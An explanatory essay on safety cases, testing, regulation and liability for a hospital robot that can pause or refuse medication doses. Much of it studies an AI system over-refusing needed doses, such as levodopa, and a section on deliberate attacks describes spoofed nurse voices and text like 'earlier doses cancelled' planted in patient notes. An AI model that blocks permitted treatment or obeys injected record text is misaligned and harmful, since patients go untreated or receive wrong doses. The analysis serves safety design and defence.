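*A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) presents a preliminary safety argument for an opioid pump that stops by itself when the patient's blood oxygen falls. Its top claim is that this pump is at least as safe as an ordinary one with respect to overdose. A pump that never delivered any opioid would also satisfy that claim, because the claim doesn't cover untreated pain. The same gap appears lower in the argument, in the claim that a lost message from the controller adds no risk because the patient gets no more drug than from an ordinary pump. But the pump eventually stops if messages don't arrive, leaving the patient in pain.

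Other work on medical devices covers the dangers of both too much and too little treatment. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), a set of non-binding recommendations, counts delivering too much, too little or too late as delivery errors. Weinstock's example divides the hazards into over-infusion and under-infusion. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (2026) notes that overtreatment and undertreatment by automatic devices such as insulin pumps and pacemakers can both be fatal.

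The case for a medication robot should therefore divide at the top into two claims:

- The robot stops harmful doses.
- The robot does not block needed doses or delay them dangerously.

Each branch of the safety case needs its own limit on harm, so that success in one can't offset failure in the other. A single claim that the robot does more good than harm would be simpler, and comparing good with harm is the right way to set a refusal threshold, but in a safety case such a claim could hide a serious problem. Suppose that in a year the robot stops 400 duplicate doses of paracetamol, most of them harmless, and causes five patients with Parkinson's disease to miss their levodopa. The benefits might outweigh the harm overall, but those five patients did not benefit, and the hospital could probably have protected them by changing one rule.

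The evidence for both branches of the safety case must also come from the same software with the same settings. Otherwise, a maker could set the robot to refuse on slight suspicion and measure how many harmful doses it stops, then set it to refuse only when nearly certain and measure how few correct doses it blocks. Both results would look excellent, but no robot in use on a ward would achieve both at once.

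### A robot that may pause a dose but not cancel it

Imagine a robot that may hold a doubtful dose for up to 20 minutes while it calls a pharmacist. If nobody has decided by then, it must offer the dose to the nurse with a warning. Only a clinician can cancel the dose. The robot carries 40 medicines, and the hospital has left weekly methotrexate and similar drugs off the list because a wrong dose of those would call for a block, not a pause. The top of its safety case might look like this:

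- **Top claim:** The robot is acceptably safe for fetching the 40 listed medicines on this ward.
  - *Context:* The patients are adults, nurses can also get every medicine from a drawer, and a pharmacist is on call day and night. "Acceptably safe" means that the harm in each branch stays below a limit set by the hospital's medication safety committee.
  - *Assumption:* Nurses record each dose within ten minutes of giving it.
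  - *Strategy:* Argue separately about harmful doses and needed doses.
- **Claim A:** The robot stops harmful doses.
  - *A1:* It identifies the patient and the medicine correctly. *Evidence:* scanning trials on the ward.
  - *A2:* It detects duplicates, excessive doses and listed interactions. *Evidence:* its results on past instructions that pharmacists have already judged.
  - *A3:* The compartment stays locked during a pause unless someone uses the emergency release. *Evidence:* an inspection of the design, and attempts to open the lock with false approvals.
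- **Claim B:** The robot does not block needed doses or delay them dangerously.
  - *B1:* It seldom pauses a correct instruction. *Evidence:* several weeks in which the checker runs silently and pharmacists review what it would have paused.
  - *B2:* No pause lasts longer than 20 minutes. *Evidence:* tests of the timer, including some in which nobody answers.
  - *B3:* It never pauses a drug on the emergency list. *Evidence:* a test of every drug on that list, with and without a network connection.

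B2 has a gap. A timer test can show that the robot offers the levodopa after 20 minutes, but by then the nurse may be with another patient, and the tablets could sit in the open compartment for an hour. The argument needs another claim, that the patient takes the dose soon after the pause ends, and the evidence for it has to measure the time from the nurse's request until the patient swallows the tablets. Weinstock compares such intermediate claims to stepping stones and says the FDA was finding too few of them in manufacturers' submissions.

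The time limit in branch B also weakens branch A. Suppose the checker detects 45 of 50 harmful instructions, and one call in ten goes unanswered. The robot will then offer four or five of the detected doses after 20 minutes. If nurses accept them all, the robot stops about 81% of harmful doses, although the checker detects 90%. A maker who quoted the 90% as evidence for claim A would omit the effect of the time limit.

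### Six hazards and what would control them

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and traces each hazard to at least one tested control. The FDA also asks makers to consider four groups of hazards that a safety control can itself create. For the pause, the first is that the robot fails to pause a duplicate or the nurse ignores the pause. The second is that the pause may itself be dangerous, as it would be with adrenaline. The third is that it may come at the wrong moment, such as after the nurse has taken the tablets out. The fourth is that it may end just before the pharmacist rings back, or last until the next dose is due.

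The table shows the start of such an analysis for the example robot. Its entries are proposals and would need checking on a real ward.

| Hazard | Cause | Control | Evidence required | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Two patients have swapped beds, or the nurse gives the wrong name | The robot scans the wristband before it hands over the medicine | Trials with swapped beds, shared surnames and damaged wristbands | A patient is wearing someone else's wristband |
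| Stale record | Another nurse gives a dose while the robot is on its way | The robot checks the record again at the bedside and shows when it last changed | Observers' timings of doses, compared with the times in the record | Nobody has entered the dose yet |
| Missed duplicate | A product's ingredients are missing from the drug vocabulary | The robot adds up doses by ingredient and sends unknown products to a pharmacist | Known duplicates mixed in with ordinary requests, and a review of doses that raised no alarm | The patient takes tablets brought from home |
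| False refusal of an urgent drug | The record gives the wrong usual dose, or no reason for the prescription | The robot has an emergency list, shorter time limits for some drugs and an emergency release | Times from request to swallowed or injected dose, in drills and in use | The drug is urgent for a reason that nobody foresaw |
| Unanswered escalation | The pharmacist is busy, or the phone system is down | The robot calls a second and third person and keeps the request on the nurse's list | Unannounced test calls at night and at weekends | Everyone on the list is at the same emergency |
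| Habitual overruling | Most of the robot's refusals are wrong | The hospital removes or softens the worst rules, and a pharmacist reviews every emergency release | The share of justified refusals that nurses overrule, month by month | A rare correct refusal looks like all the wrong ones |

An unrecorded dose is probably the worst remaining risk because it defeats the controls for both stale records and missed duplicates. The assumption that nurses record doses within ten minutes therefore needs its own evidence. A hospital that found nurses recording doses an hour late would have to fix that before it could complete claim A.

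Feng and colleagues also list the hazard that caregivers may check the patient less often once a robot is also doing so. In an invented example, nurses working alone catch 60 of every 100 duplicate doses. After a robot arrives that catches 90%, they relax and catch only 30% of what it misses. Seven duplicates then reach patients instead of 40, but when the robot isn't working, 70 do. Feng and colleagues would rely on training and on an alarm to alert caregivers when the system fails. Training records are weak evidence that nurses will keep checking, since they show only attendance. It would be better to count how often nurses look up the last dose themselves, before the robot arrives and again six months later.

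### Why "stop" is not a safe state

Engineers often design a machine to move to a safe state when something fails. For a circular saw, that state is off. A medication robot should also stop its arm if it is about to hit someone, but stopping the supply of medicines may put patients in more danger, and no single state is safe for every drug.

The opioid pump's design addresses network failure for one drug. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania explain that a pump may never receive the command to stop if the network has failed. The controller therefore sends permission to run for a limited time, which Feng and colleagues call a ticket. If no new ticket arrives before the old one expires, the pump stops. A ticket must last no longer than the pump can safely run without supervision, which the designers have to calculate.

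The same design could kill a patient who needs noradrenaline to maintain blood pressure. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review of machines that adjust such drugs automatically, warns that a communication failure can delay treatment or leave an outdated command running. It recommends regular "heartbeat" signals, whose absence reveals the fault, along with fallback modes and agreed triggers for a person to take over. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes an earlier design in which a central computer sends each device a list of modes instead of a single one. If the next list doesn't arrive, the device works through the modes it already has and enters its fail-safe mode only at the end.

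A ward robot could also step down gradually when it loses its link to the medication record. Suppose the link fails at 15:52.

1. **The robot detects the failure.** It asks the record system for a reply every few seconds. Without this check, an old list of doses would look exactly like a current one.
2. **It tells the staff.** "I lost the medication record at 15:52. I can't see any doses given since then."
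3. **It works from its saved copy.** If a nurse asks for co-codamol at 16:00, the copy still shows the paracetamol from 14:00, and the robot pauses as usual. If the copy shows no conflict, the robot asks whether the patient has had anything containing paracetamol since 15:52.
4. **It keeps urgent medicines moving.** It hands over adrenaline at once. If it is already carrying an antibiotic, it goes on to the bedside and asks its question there.
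5. **It stops checking when the copy is too old.** After an hour, say, it announces that it can no longer check doses. Nurses then open its compartments with their cards, as they would an ordinary cabinet, and check each dose against a paper chart.
6. **It catches up before it resumes.** When the link returns, the robot enters the doses it handed over and waits for the nurses to enter theirs.

The third step relies on an old copy being better evidence of a conflict than of no conflict. A dose the patient received at 14:00 still matters at 16:00, so a conflict in the old copy is usually real, although the nurse may know of a correction that the copy lacks. Finding no conflict becomes less reassuring as the copy ages, because a colleague may have given the patient something since. The hour in the fifth step is a guess, and a hospital would have to set the time for each drug.

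Two controls can also fail together. If the robot uses the ward's wireless network both to read the record and to phone the pharmacist, one network fault will disable both, and no one will respond if the robot pauses at 16:00. The FDA says a hazard analysis should consider such common-cause failures. The robot should have another way to make calls, such as a mobile connection, or it should ask the nurse to telephone. The hospital should then practise with the network switched off, because the people who wrote the plan may not have noticed what else depends on the network.

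### Arguing about software that learns

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is the best published example of this kind of work for an AI system that recommends doses. It examines the AI Clinician, an experimental program that learned from hospital records to recommend fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The paper follows a method from the University of York called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which links the dangers of the whole system to requirements for the part that learns.

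They worked with expert clinicians to define four hazardous decisions. Two were undertreatment, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. The other two were overtreatment, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. These are also the two branches of the robot's case.

Festor and colleagues then checked for these hazardous decisions at 984,269 points in the records of intensive care patients. The doctors had made one at 21,489 points (2.2%), and the original program would have made one at 20,079. After the researchers retrained the program with a penalty for each hazardous decision, the number fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

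This evidence is useful but would fill only part of a safety case. Nobody treated a patient on the program's advice, and the study didn't measure what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions. Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate, for instance when a patient was dying and active treatment had ended, which makes the program look better by comparison. The penalty made the program less likely to make hazardous choices but didn't rule them out, so nearly 19,000 remained. A robot's rule checker, by contrast, can forbid a fifth gram of paracetamol. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and left testing in actual use for later.

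The comparison with doctors is typical of AI safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI systems often have no agreed right answers to test against, so their makers argue that they are no worse than what people use now. For a medication robot, this can be a very low standard. In the British emergency departments that audited insulin and levodopa, only a third of doses came within 30 minutes of the right time, and a robot could match that record while doing a great deal of harm. The limits for branch B should be based on how much delay each drug allows.

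Lee and colleagues also point out that a company other than the system's owner may update the underlying model without notice. If that happened to the language model in a medication robot, the evidence about how well it understands nurses' requests would no longer apply. The evidence about the rule checker would still hold if the checker is a separate program. The safety case should state which software version each test used, to show which claims need retesting after an update. Until someone has retested them, the robot should keep using the old model or, if the supplier has withdrawn that model, take requests from a menu.

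In the English NHS, the maker of health software writes a clinical safety case for the product under a standard called DCB0129, and the hospital or other organisation that uses the software writes one for its own setting under DCB0160. Each keeps a log of hazards and appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. This division would suit a medication robot well, because the maker can show that the checker adds up paracetamol correctly, but only the hospital can confirm that a pharmacist is available at three in the morning.

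### Bias, paperwork and rare events

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for this. One example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, and that they missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

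One reply is to include the objections in the safety case. In the 2021 version of GSN, a critic can attach a challenge to any claim, assumption or piece of evidence. The challenge can be a counter-argument with its own support, or a single fact that undermines the original. Suppose the robot's safety case includes the claim that pharmacists answer within ten minutes, supported by the call log for March. A night nurse attaches another log, in which 6 of 20 calls after midnight went unanswered, and the claim is marked as defeated. The hospital might then add a second pharmacist to the rota and repeat the test calls. If every call is answered, it can restore the claim. The challenge stays in the diagram, so later readers can see where the weak point was.

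Attaching challenges to a safety case works only if someone wants to find problems. The maker's own engineers may attach a few easy challenges and answer them all. An independent reviewer is more likely to look for hard ones, but independence isn't enough. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved the work without checking it properly. A hospital should give its reviewers access to the robot and the raw test results as well as the safety case, and ask them to argue that the robot is unsafe. Good reviewers would include night nurses and patients who need their medication at exact times.

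A safety case can also become mere paperwork. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which the case only approves a decision already made, and "shelf-ware", a case that nobody opens again after the system goes into use. They also report an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They criticise much of the recent work on advanced AI models for starting too late, by arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous.

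Infusion pumps show that the problem is practical. The FDA first proposed safety cases for them in 2010, after many recalls and reports of harm. A few months later, an FDA branch chief judged the early attempts inadequate, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Weinstock hoped that reusable arguments would help. For a standard part such as a keypad, the maker could state that the usual argument applies and supply a checklist of evidence, and the FDA could review the device without reading the argument. This is sensible for a keypad, but it would invite the box-ticking that critics fear if applied to a robot's refusals, because the argument for those depends on who works on the ward and how they behave.

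Weak evidence about rare events is a harder problem to solve. Suppose that one instruction in 100,000 would kill the patient if the robot carried it out. A ward that gives the robot 1,000 instructions a month will receive such an instruction about once every eight years, so a year without a death is almost no evidence that the robot is safe. Past data may not help much, because records of robots at work rarely contain catastrophic failures, as Kim, Chen and colleagues note.

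The usual reply is to argue from the design as well as from test results. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. Similarly, an engineer can inspect the robot's lock and show that it cannot open without the checker's approval or the emergency release, even in situations that no test has produced. *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* took a similar approach to automatic drug infusion, combining a detailed simulation of the patient with a simpler model that software could check exhaustively. But these methods can't show how often nurses will forget to record a dose, or whether they will believe the one refusal in a year that matters.

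The safety case should at least show how much depends on claims like those. GSN allows a separate confidence argument about how far to trust a piece of evidence and what would follow if it were wrong. The standard's example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on the design documents, although a patient might have altered the pump. The argument for relying on the documents anyway is partly that nobody has reported such tampering, which is a weak reason, and partly that the pump's own checks would probably detect it, which is a stronger one. With the robot, nothing would detect an unrecorded dose, so a reader should have much less confidence in claim A than the checker's test results suggest.

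Judging whether an argument is good enough is still partly subjective, as Weinstock admits, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of medical devices built with and without safety cases. The method is still worth using for a medication robot, mainly because it forces the maker and the hospital to write down what they might otherwise take for granted. They also have to be willing to accept that a claim is unproved and change the robot's job accordingly. For example, if the hospital can't show that anyone answers calls at night, the robot should be limited to giving warnings between midnight and six.

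## Testing, approving and monitoring the robot

Before a hospital lets a robot pause doses, it needs to measure things that can't be worked out from the design, such as how often the robot would stop a correct dose. It can do this in stages, starting with tests in which a mistake can't reach a patient. Kernbach, Brat, Topol and colleagues have proposed a similar order for humanoid robots in operating theatres, according to humanoid.guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles*. They would start with laboratory and simulation tests, then allow low-risk jobs, such as stocking supplies, under close supervision. Nobody appears to have published such a plan for a robot that can refuse to give medicines, so the stages and limits below are a proposal.

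### From old records to a working ward

| Stage | What happens | What justifies the next stage | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past records | The checker judges instructions that nurses gave months ago | It detects at least 95% of the conflicts that pharmacists found, and engineers can explain each miss | A software update changes its answers |
| Simulation with planted errors | Nurses use the real robot on a mock ward | It hands over every emergency drug, and no pause outlasts its time limit | A lock, timer or call fails |
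| Silent running | On a real ward, the robot logs what it would refuse but carries out every instruction | It would have falsely refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent instructions, and its other refusals would have prevented more harm than they caused | Nurses record doses too late for the checker to rely on |
| Supervised use | The robot pauses real doses while an observer stands by to release them | Patients get urgent doses no later than before, and someone answers every call in time | A pause seriously harms a patient or makes one miss an urgent dose |
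| Wider use | The hospital adds wards, drugs and night shifts one at a time | Each new ward passes its own silent run | Any measure that the hospital tracks crosses its limit |

In a replay, the checker must work from the record as it stood when the nurse made the request. Suppose a nurse gave paracetamol at 14:00 but entered it at 14:40, and a colleague asked for co-codamol at 14:20. The finished record includes the 14:00 dose, so a replay that used it would show the checker catching a duplicate paracetamol dose that it would have missed on the day. The test data must therefore include the time of each entry as well as the time of each dose.

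In the simulation, testers can swap two wristbands, order a tenfold overdose or have the pharmacist not answer the phone. They should also make the robot refuse some correct doses, to see whether nurses notice and overrule it. The machinery can be tested on a rig, without nurses. The FDA's *Remote Medication Management System* (2007), guidance on dispensers that a health professional programs remotely, recommends bench tests that represent three years of use. For a robot that receives 1,000 instructions a month, that is 36,000 handovers.

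Silent running, in which the robot records its refusals without acting on them, is the best way to count false refusals because a mistaken one doesn't delay anyone's medication. Pharmacists should judge the instructions without knowing which ones the robot would have refused. A hospital can't let a tenfold opioid overdose go ahead to protect the experiment, so a pharmacist should receive alarms about the most dangerous instructions in real time and phone the ward. Researchers can still count the robot's original decision in these cases.

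Silent running can't test how nurses behave when the robot actually withholds tablets. They may wait, argue, or get tablets from the drawer instead. Supervised use tests this, and it should start in the daytime with a few drugs for which a short delay does little harm.

Expanding to other wards will probably be slow. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse Led Innovation* describes an American pilot that took three years to try three robots across more than 80 inpatient units. The robots were meant to relieve nurses of nonclinical work, but the team still built a system to monitor them in real time.

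### How many instructions are enough

Suppose the robot handles n urgent instructions and falsely refuses none of them. If its true rate of false refusals is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the robot falsely refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent instructions, a hospital therefore needs to record about 3,000 of them with no false refusals. A ward that gives its robot 50 urgent instructions a month would need five years. Twenty such wards could do it in three months, provided their robots all use the same software and settings.

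A small test can't rule out a high failure rate. *Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) mentions SRT-H, a surgical robot that clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders outside the body without human control. Even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

A good robot can also fail a demanding test by bad luck. If its true rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the target, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 instructions without a false refusal. The hospital can allow for a few failures by planning a longer test:

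| False refusals in the test | Urgent instructions needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The hospital has to choose the length of the test run in advance. If a robot's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, each run of 3,000 trials has a 5% chance of showing no errors. A maker who tries ten runs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one without errors, and could then report only that one.

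All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent, and instructions on a ward often aren't. A patient who takes levodopa six times a day for ten days accounts for 60 instructions. The robot may refuse all 60 if his record gives the wrong dose, and will probably refuse none if the record is right. Fifty such patients would provide 3,000 instructions but only about 50 independent trials. If the robot made no errors, the hospital could conclude only that it fails fewer than about 6% of patients, so the hospital should count patients as well as instructions.

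Testing for missed conflicts takes even longer in ordinary use, because harmful instructions are rare. Testers can show that the robot misses fewer than 1% of them only if it catches about 300 in a row. If one instruction in 200 is harmful, those 300 would be spread among about 60,000 instructions, and pharmacists would have to review all 60,000 to be sure of finding every harmful one. Testing with planted errors is much quicker, but it only covers mistakes that someone has thought of.

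### Testing against deliberate attacks

The 3/n rule is no help against an attacker, who will look for the one input in a million that makes the robot fail. *Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, a 2026 perspective article in npj Health Systems, addresses this problem in robots that run on large general-purpose AI models. As Nandi reports, it proposes a framework of six gates, with safety checks throughout the robot's life. It requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs from the start. It also recommends input filters that screen for meaning instead of keywords, and red-teaming, in which testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sound.

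To red-team a medication robot, testers could play it a recording of a nurse's voice or add "earlier doses cancelled" to a patient's notes. If only the rule checker can open the lock, neither trick should release a drug. Testers should also try to make the robot refuse everything. Someone who broke into the record system and added false opioid doses could leave a whole ward in pain, because the rule checker would refuse real doses, as designed. The framework consists of recommendations, not test results.

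### What to track once the robot is in use

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | Harmful instructions in a random sample of those that the robot carried out, plus incident reports | Incident reports alone include only errors that someone noticed |
| False refusals | Correct instructions refused ÷ all correct instructions | Nurses may fetch the drug themselves and not report the refusal as wrong |
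| Delay to dose | Minutes from when the dose was due until the patient takes it | An average can hide a few very long delays |
| Overruling rate | Refusals overruled ÷ all refusals, separately for justified and false ones | A low rate may mean that nurses have stopped arguing |
| Unanswered calls | Calls that nobody answers within the time limit, by hour of the day | Good daytime figures can hide bad nights |
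| Differences between patient groups | All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity, language, weight and illness | Small groups give very uncertain rates |

Suppose the robot falsely refuses 2% of correct instructions overall but 6% of those for patients who weigh less than 50 kg. The cause may be that some patients' weights are missing from their records, which the hospital can fix without changing the robot. A low rate in a small group can also mislead. If the robot has falsely refused none of 60 correct instructions for patients who need an interpreter, the true rate could still be about 5%.

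Monthly totals can also be slow to show a rise in false refusals of urgent drugs. If the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a ward with 50 urgent instructions a month has only a 39% chance of seeing a false refusal in the first month. A pharmacist should therefore investigate every refusal of an urgent drug on the day it happens.

If a measure crosses its limit, the hospital can switch the robot from refusals to warnings. This is risky when nurses have come to rely on the refusals, so they need to know at once that the robot will no longer refuse any instructions. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which covers devices that adjust treatment using a sensor, such as automatic insulin pumps, lists complacency and loss of skill among the hazards of automation. The FDA also recommends that makers have a process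 for noticing changes to parts that other companies supply, which for this robot would include the language model and the drug vocabulary.

### The law in the United States

American rules depend on whether the robot's checking software is a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must also support a health professional or make recommendations to one, and let that person review the reasons for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

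The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions, so a screen that shows a nurse the warning "this would make 5 grams" could also be exempt from device law. A robot that withholds the tablets probably wouldn't be, because the exemption doesn't cover software meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement. This is an inference, since the guidance doesn't discuss robots. Some cases are clearer, because the FDA treats software as a device if it advises patients or family carers, supports urgent decisions, or follows a stream of readings such as glucose every half hour. A robot that checks doses for someone at home would meet the first of these conditions, which is enough to make it a device.

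The closest existing type of device is the remote medication management system, which stores a patient's medicines and releases them at the patient's command on a schedule set by a professional. It is a class II (moderate-risk) device. In its 2007 guidance, the FDA rates the system's software as a "major level of concern" because a defect could make a patient miss a necessary medicine or take a wrong one. The device should reject a medicine it can't identify, warn the user if it fails to release a dose, and keep a full log. If the power fails, the patient must still be able to get the medicines out. The FDA's record for this type of device shows one adverse-event report for 2024, which is weak evidence about safety without the number of devices in use.

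The definition of this class doesn't cover a machine that judges whether a scheduled dose is still right, so the FDA might well treat a robot that can refuse to give a dose as a new type of device. The guidance also recommends that patients not enter any information that the device uses to manage their medicines. A home robot that corrected its record because a resident said "I never took that one" would go against this advice, although asking a carer to confirm the resident's statement might solve the problem.

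The FDA's 2023 guidance on sensor-controlled devices would matter if the robot withheld opioids based on readings from a breathing monitor. The FDA expects such devices to have a planned fallback mode for when they detect a fault. The guidance doesn't cover machine learning, which the FDA asks makers to discuss with it directly. None of these documents is binding in itself. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, so makers now have less official advice on clinical evidence.

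### The law in Europe and the UK

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires medical devices to be safe and effective in normal use. MDCG, the group of national experts that coordinates the device rules, advises in its *Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* (2021) that the maker decides a device's risk class, though authorities can challenge the decision. If several classification rules apply, the device goes in the highest class. Software that informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, and in IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A robot that can withhold insulin would probably belong in one of the upper classes, and an independent body would have to assess it before sale.

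That assessment would bring the robot's AI into the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which requires risk management, logs and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Models already on the market in August 2028 will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

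The AI Act applies differently to different parts of the robot. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside its definition of AI, so the rule checker may not be covered. The 2026 regulation also excludes AI that only assists users or adds convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. A language model that mistook one drug's name for another could endanger a patient, so a maker would be unwise to rely on this exclusion.

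In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, makers there have had stronger duties to collect safety data on devices in use and to report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. An English NHS hospital would also need the two clinical safety cases, one from the maker and one of its own.

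### What critical care nurses would accept

A robot can meet all these rules and still be unwelcome to the people who must work with it. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including one in which a robot helps move a patient and another in which an AI makes a persuasive but wrong recommendation.

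The nurses were particularly wary of robots giving medicines. One said a robot should not give them for now, though it might in the future under his supervision. Another didn't want a robot in a patient's room without him, because it could frighten the patient. A third would not trust AI with children, for whom even a small mistake could be fatal. The nurses were more comfortable with machines calculating doses, carrying things, giving reminders and handling documentation, as long as a nurse could tell them to stop.

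These limits allow a robot to fetch a medicine and hand it to a nurse. It is less clear whether they allow a robot to refuse an instruction, because the nurses wanted to be able to question, delay or override what the machine proposed, and a robot that refuses does the same to the nurse's instructions. None of the five scenarios involved a robot withholding a dose. The nurses said that monitor data can be wrong and that they check the patient before acting, which is a good reason for a robot to show its evidence and let a nurse correct it.

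Sengul and colleagues stress that the nurses were mostly imagining these systems, since 92% had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. Their average age was 28, and all worked in one city. People also don't always do what they expect to do. One nurse said that she and her colleagues question even doctors' orders, but most of the nurses who heard about Hofling's telephone experiment also predicted that they would refuse. Supervised use would provide better evidence, especially if researchers interviewed the nurses before and after.

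### Who answers for a wrongful refusal

Several nurses in Istanbul expected to be blamed if they followed bad advice from an AI system, because the system can't be held responsible. The law is more complicated, because when people and robots share control, accountability may be divided between human oversight and system malfunction, according to *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review. No court appears to have decided a case about a robot that wrongly refused to give a medicine, so the following example relies on general principles, which vary between countries.

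Suppose a robot pauses a correct dose of levodopa because the record lists the wrong usual dose. The pharmacist doesn't answer, and the patient gets his tablets three hours late, when he can no longer swallow them.

- **The maker** may be liable if the robot should have offered the tablets after 20 minutes but its timer failed, or if the instructions didn't warn that a wrong record could cause such a refusal.
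- **The hospital** may be liable if it set the time limit too long, left nobody to answer the phone, or ignored months of unanswered calls. It is also usually responsible for its employees' negligence.
- **The prescriber** may be liable for copying the wrong dose into the order without checking it.
- **The nurse** may be liable if she knew the right dose, could have taken the tablets from a drawer, and did nothing for three hours.

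More than one of them could be at fault, and the robot's log would be the main evidence, so it should preserve the record as it stood at the time of the refusal, the software version and settings, what the robot told the nurse, and every call it made. Manufacturers will have more reason to keep these details under a new EU product liability directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective.

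The nurse is in the hardest position, since she could be blamed for accepting a false refusal or for overruling a justified one. The Finnish experiments suggest the public would hold her more responsible than the robot, and RaDonda Vaught's conviction shows how serious the consequences of an override can be. A hospital can promise in writing to support a nurse who checks the patient, follows the agreed steps and records her reason. Without that promise, some nurses may decide it is safer to accept every refusal, even when the patient needs the drug.
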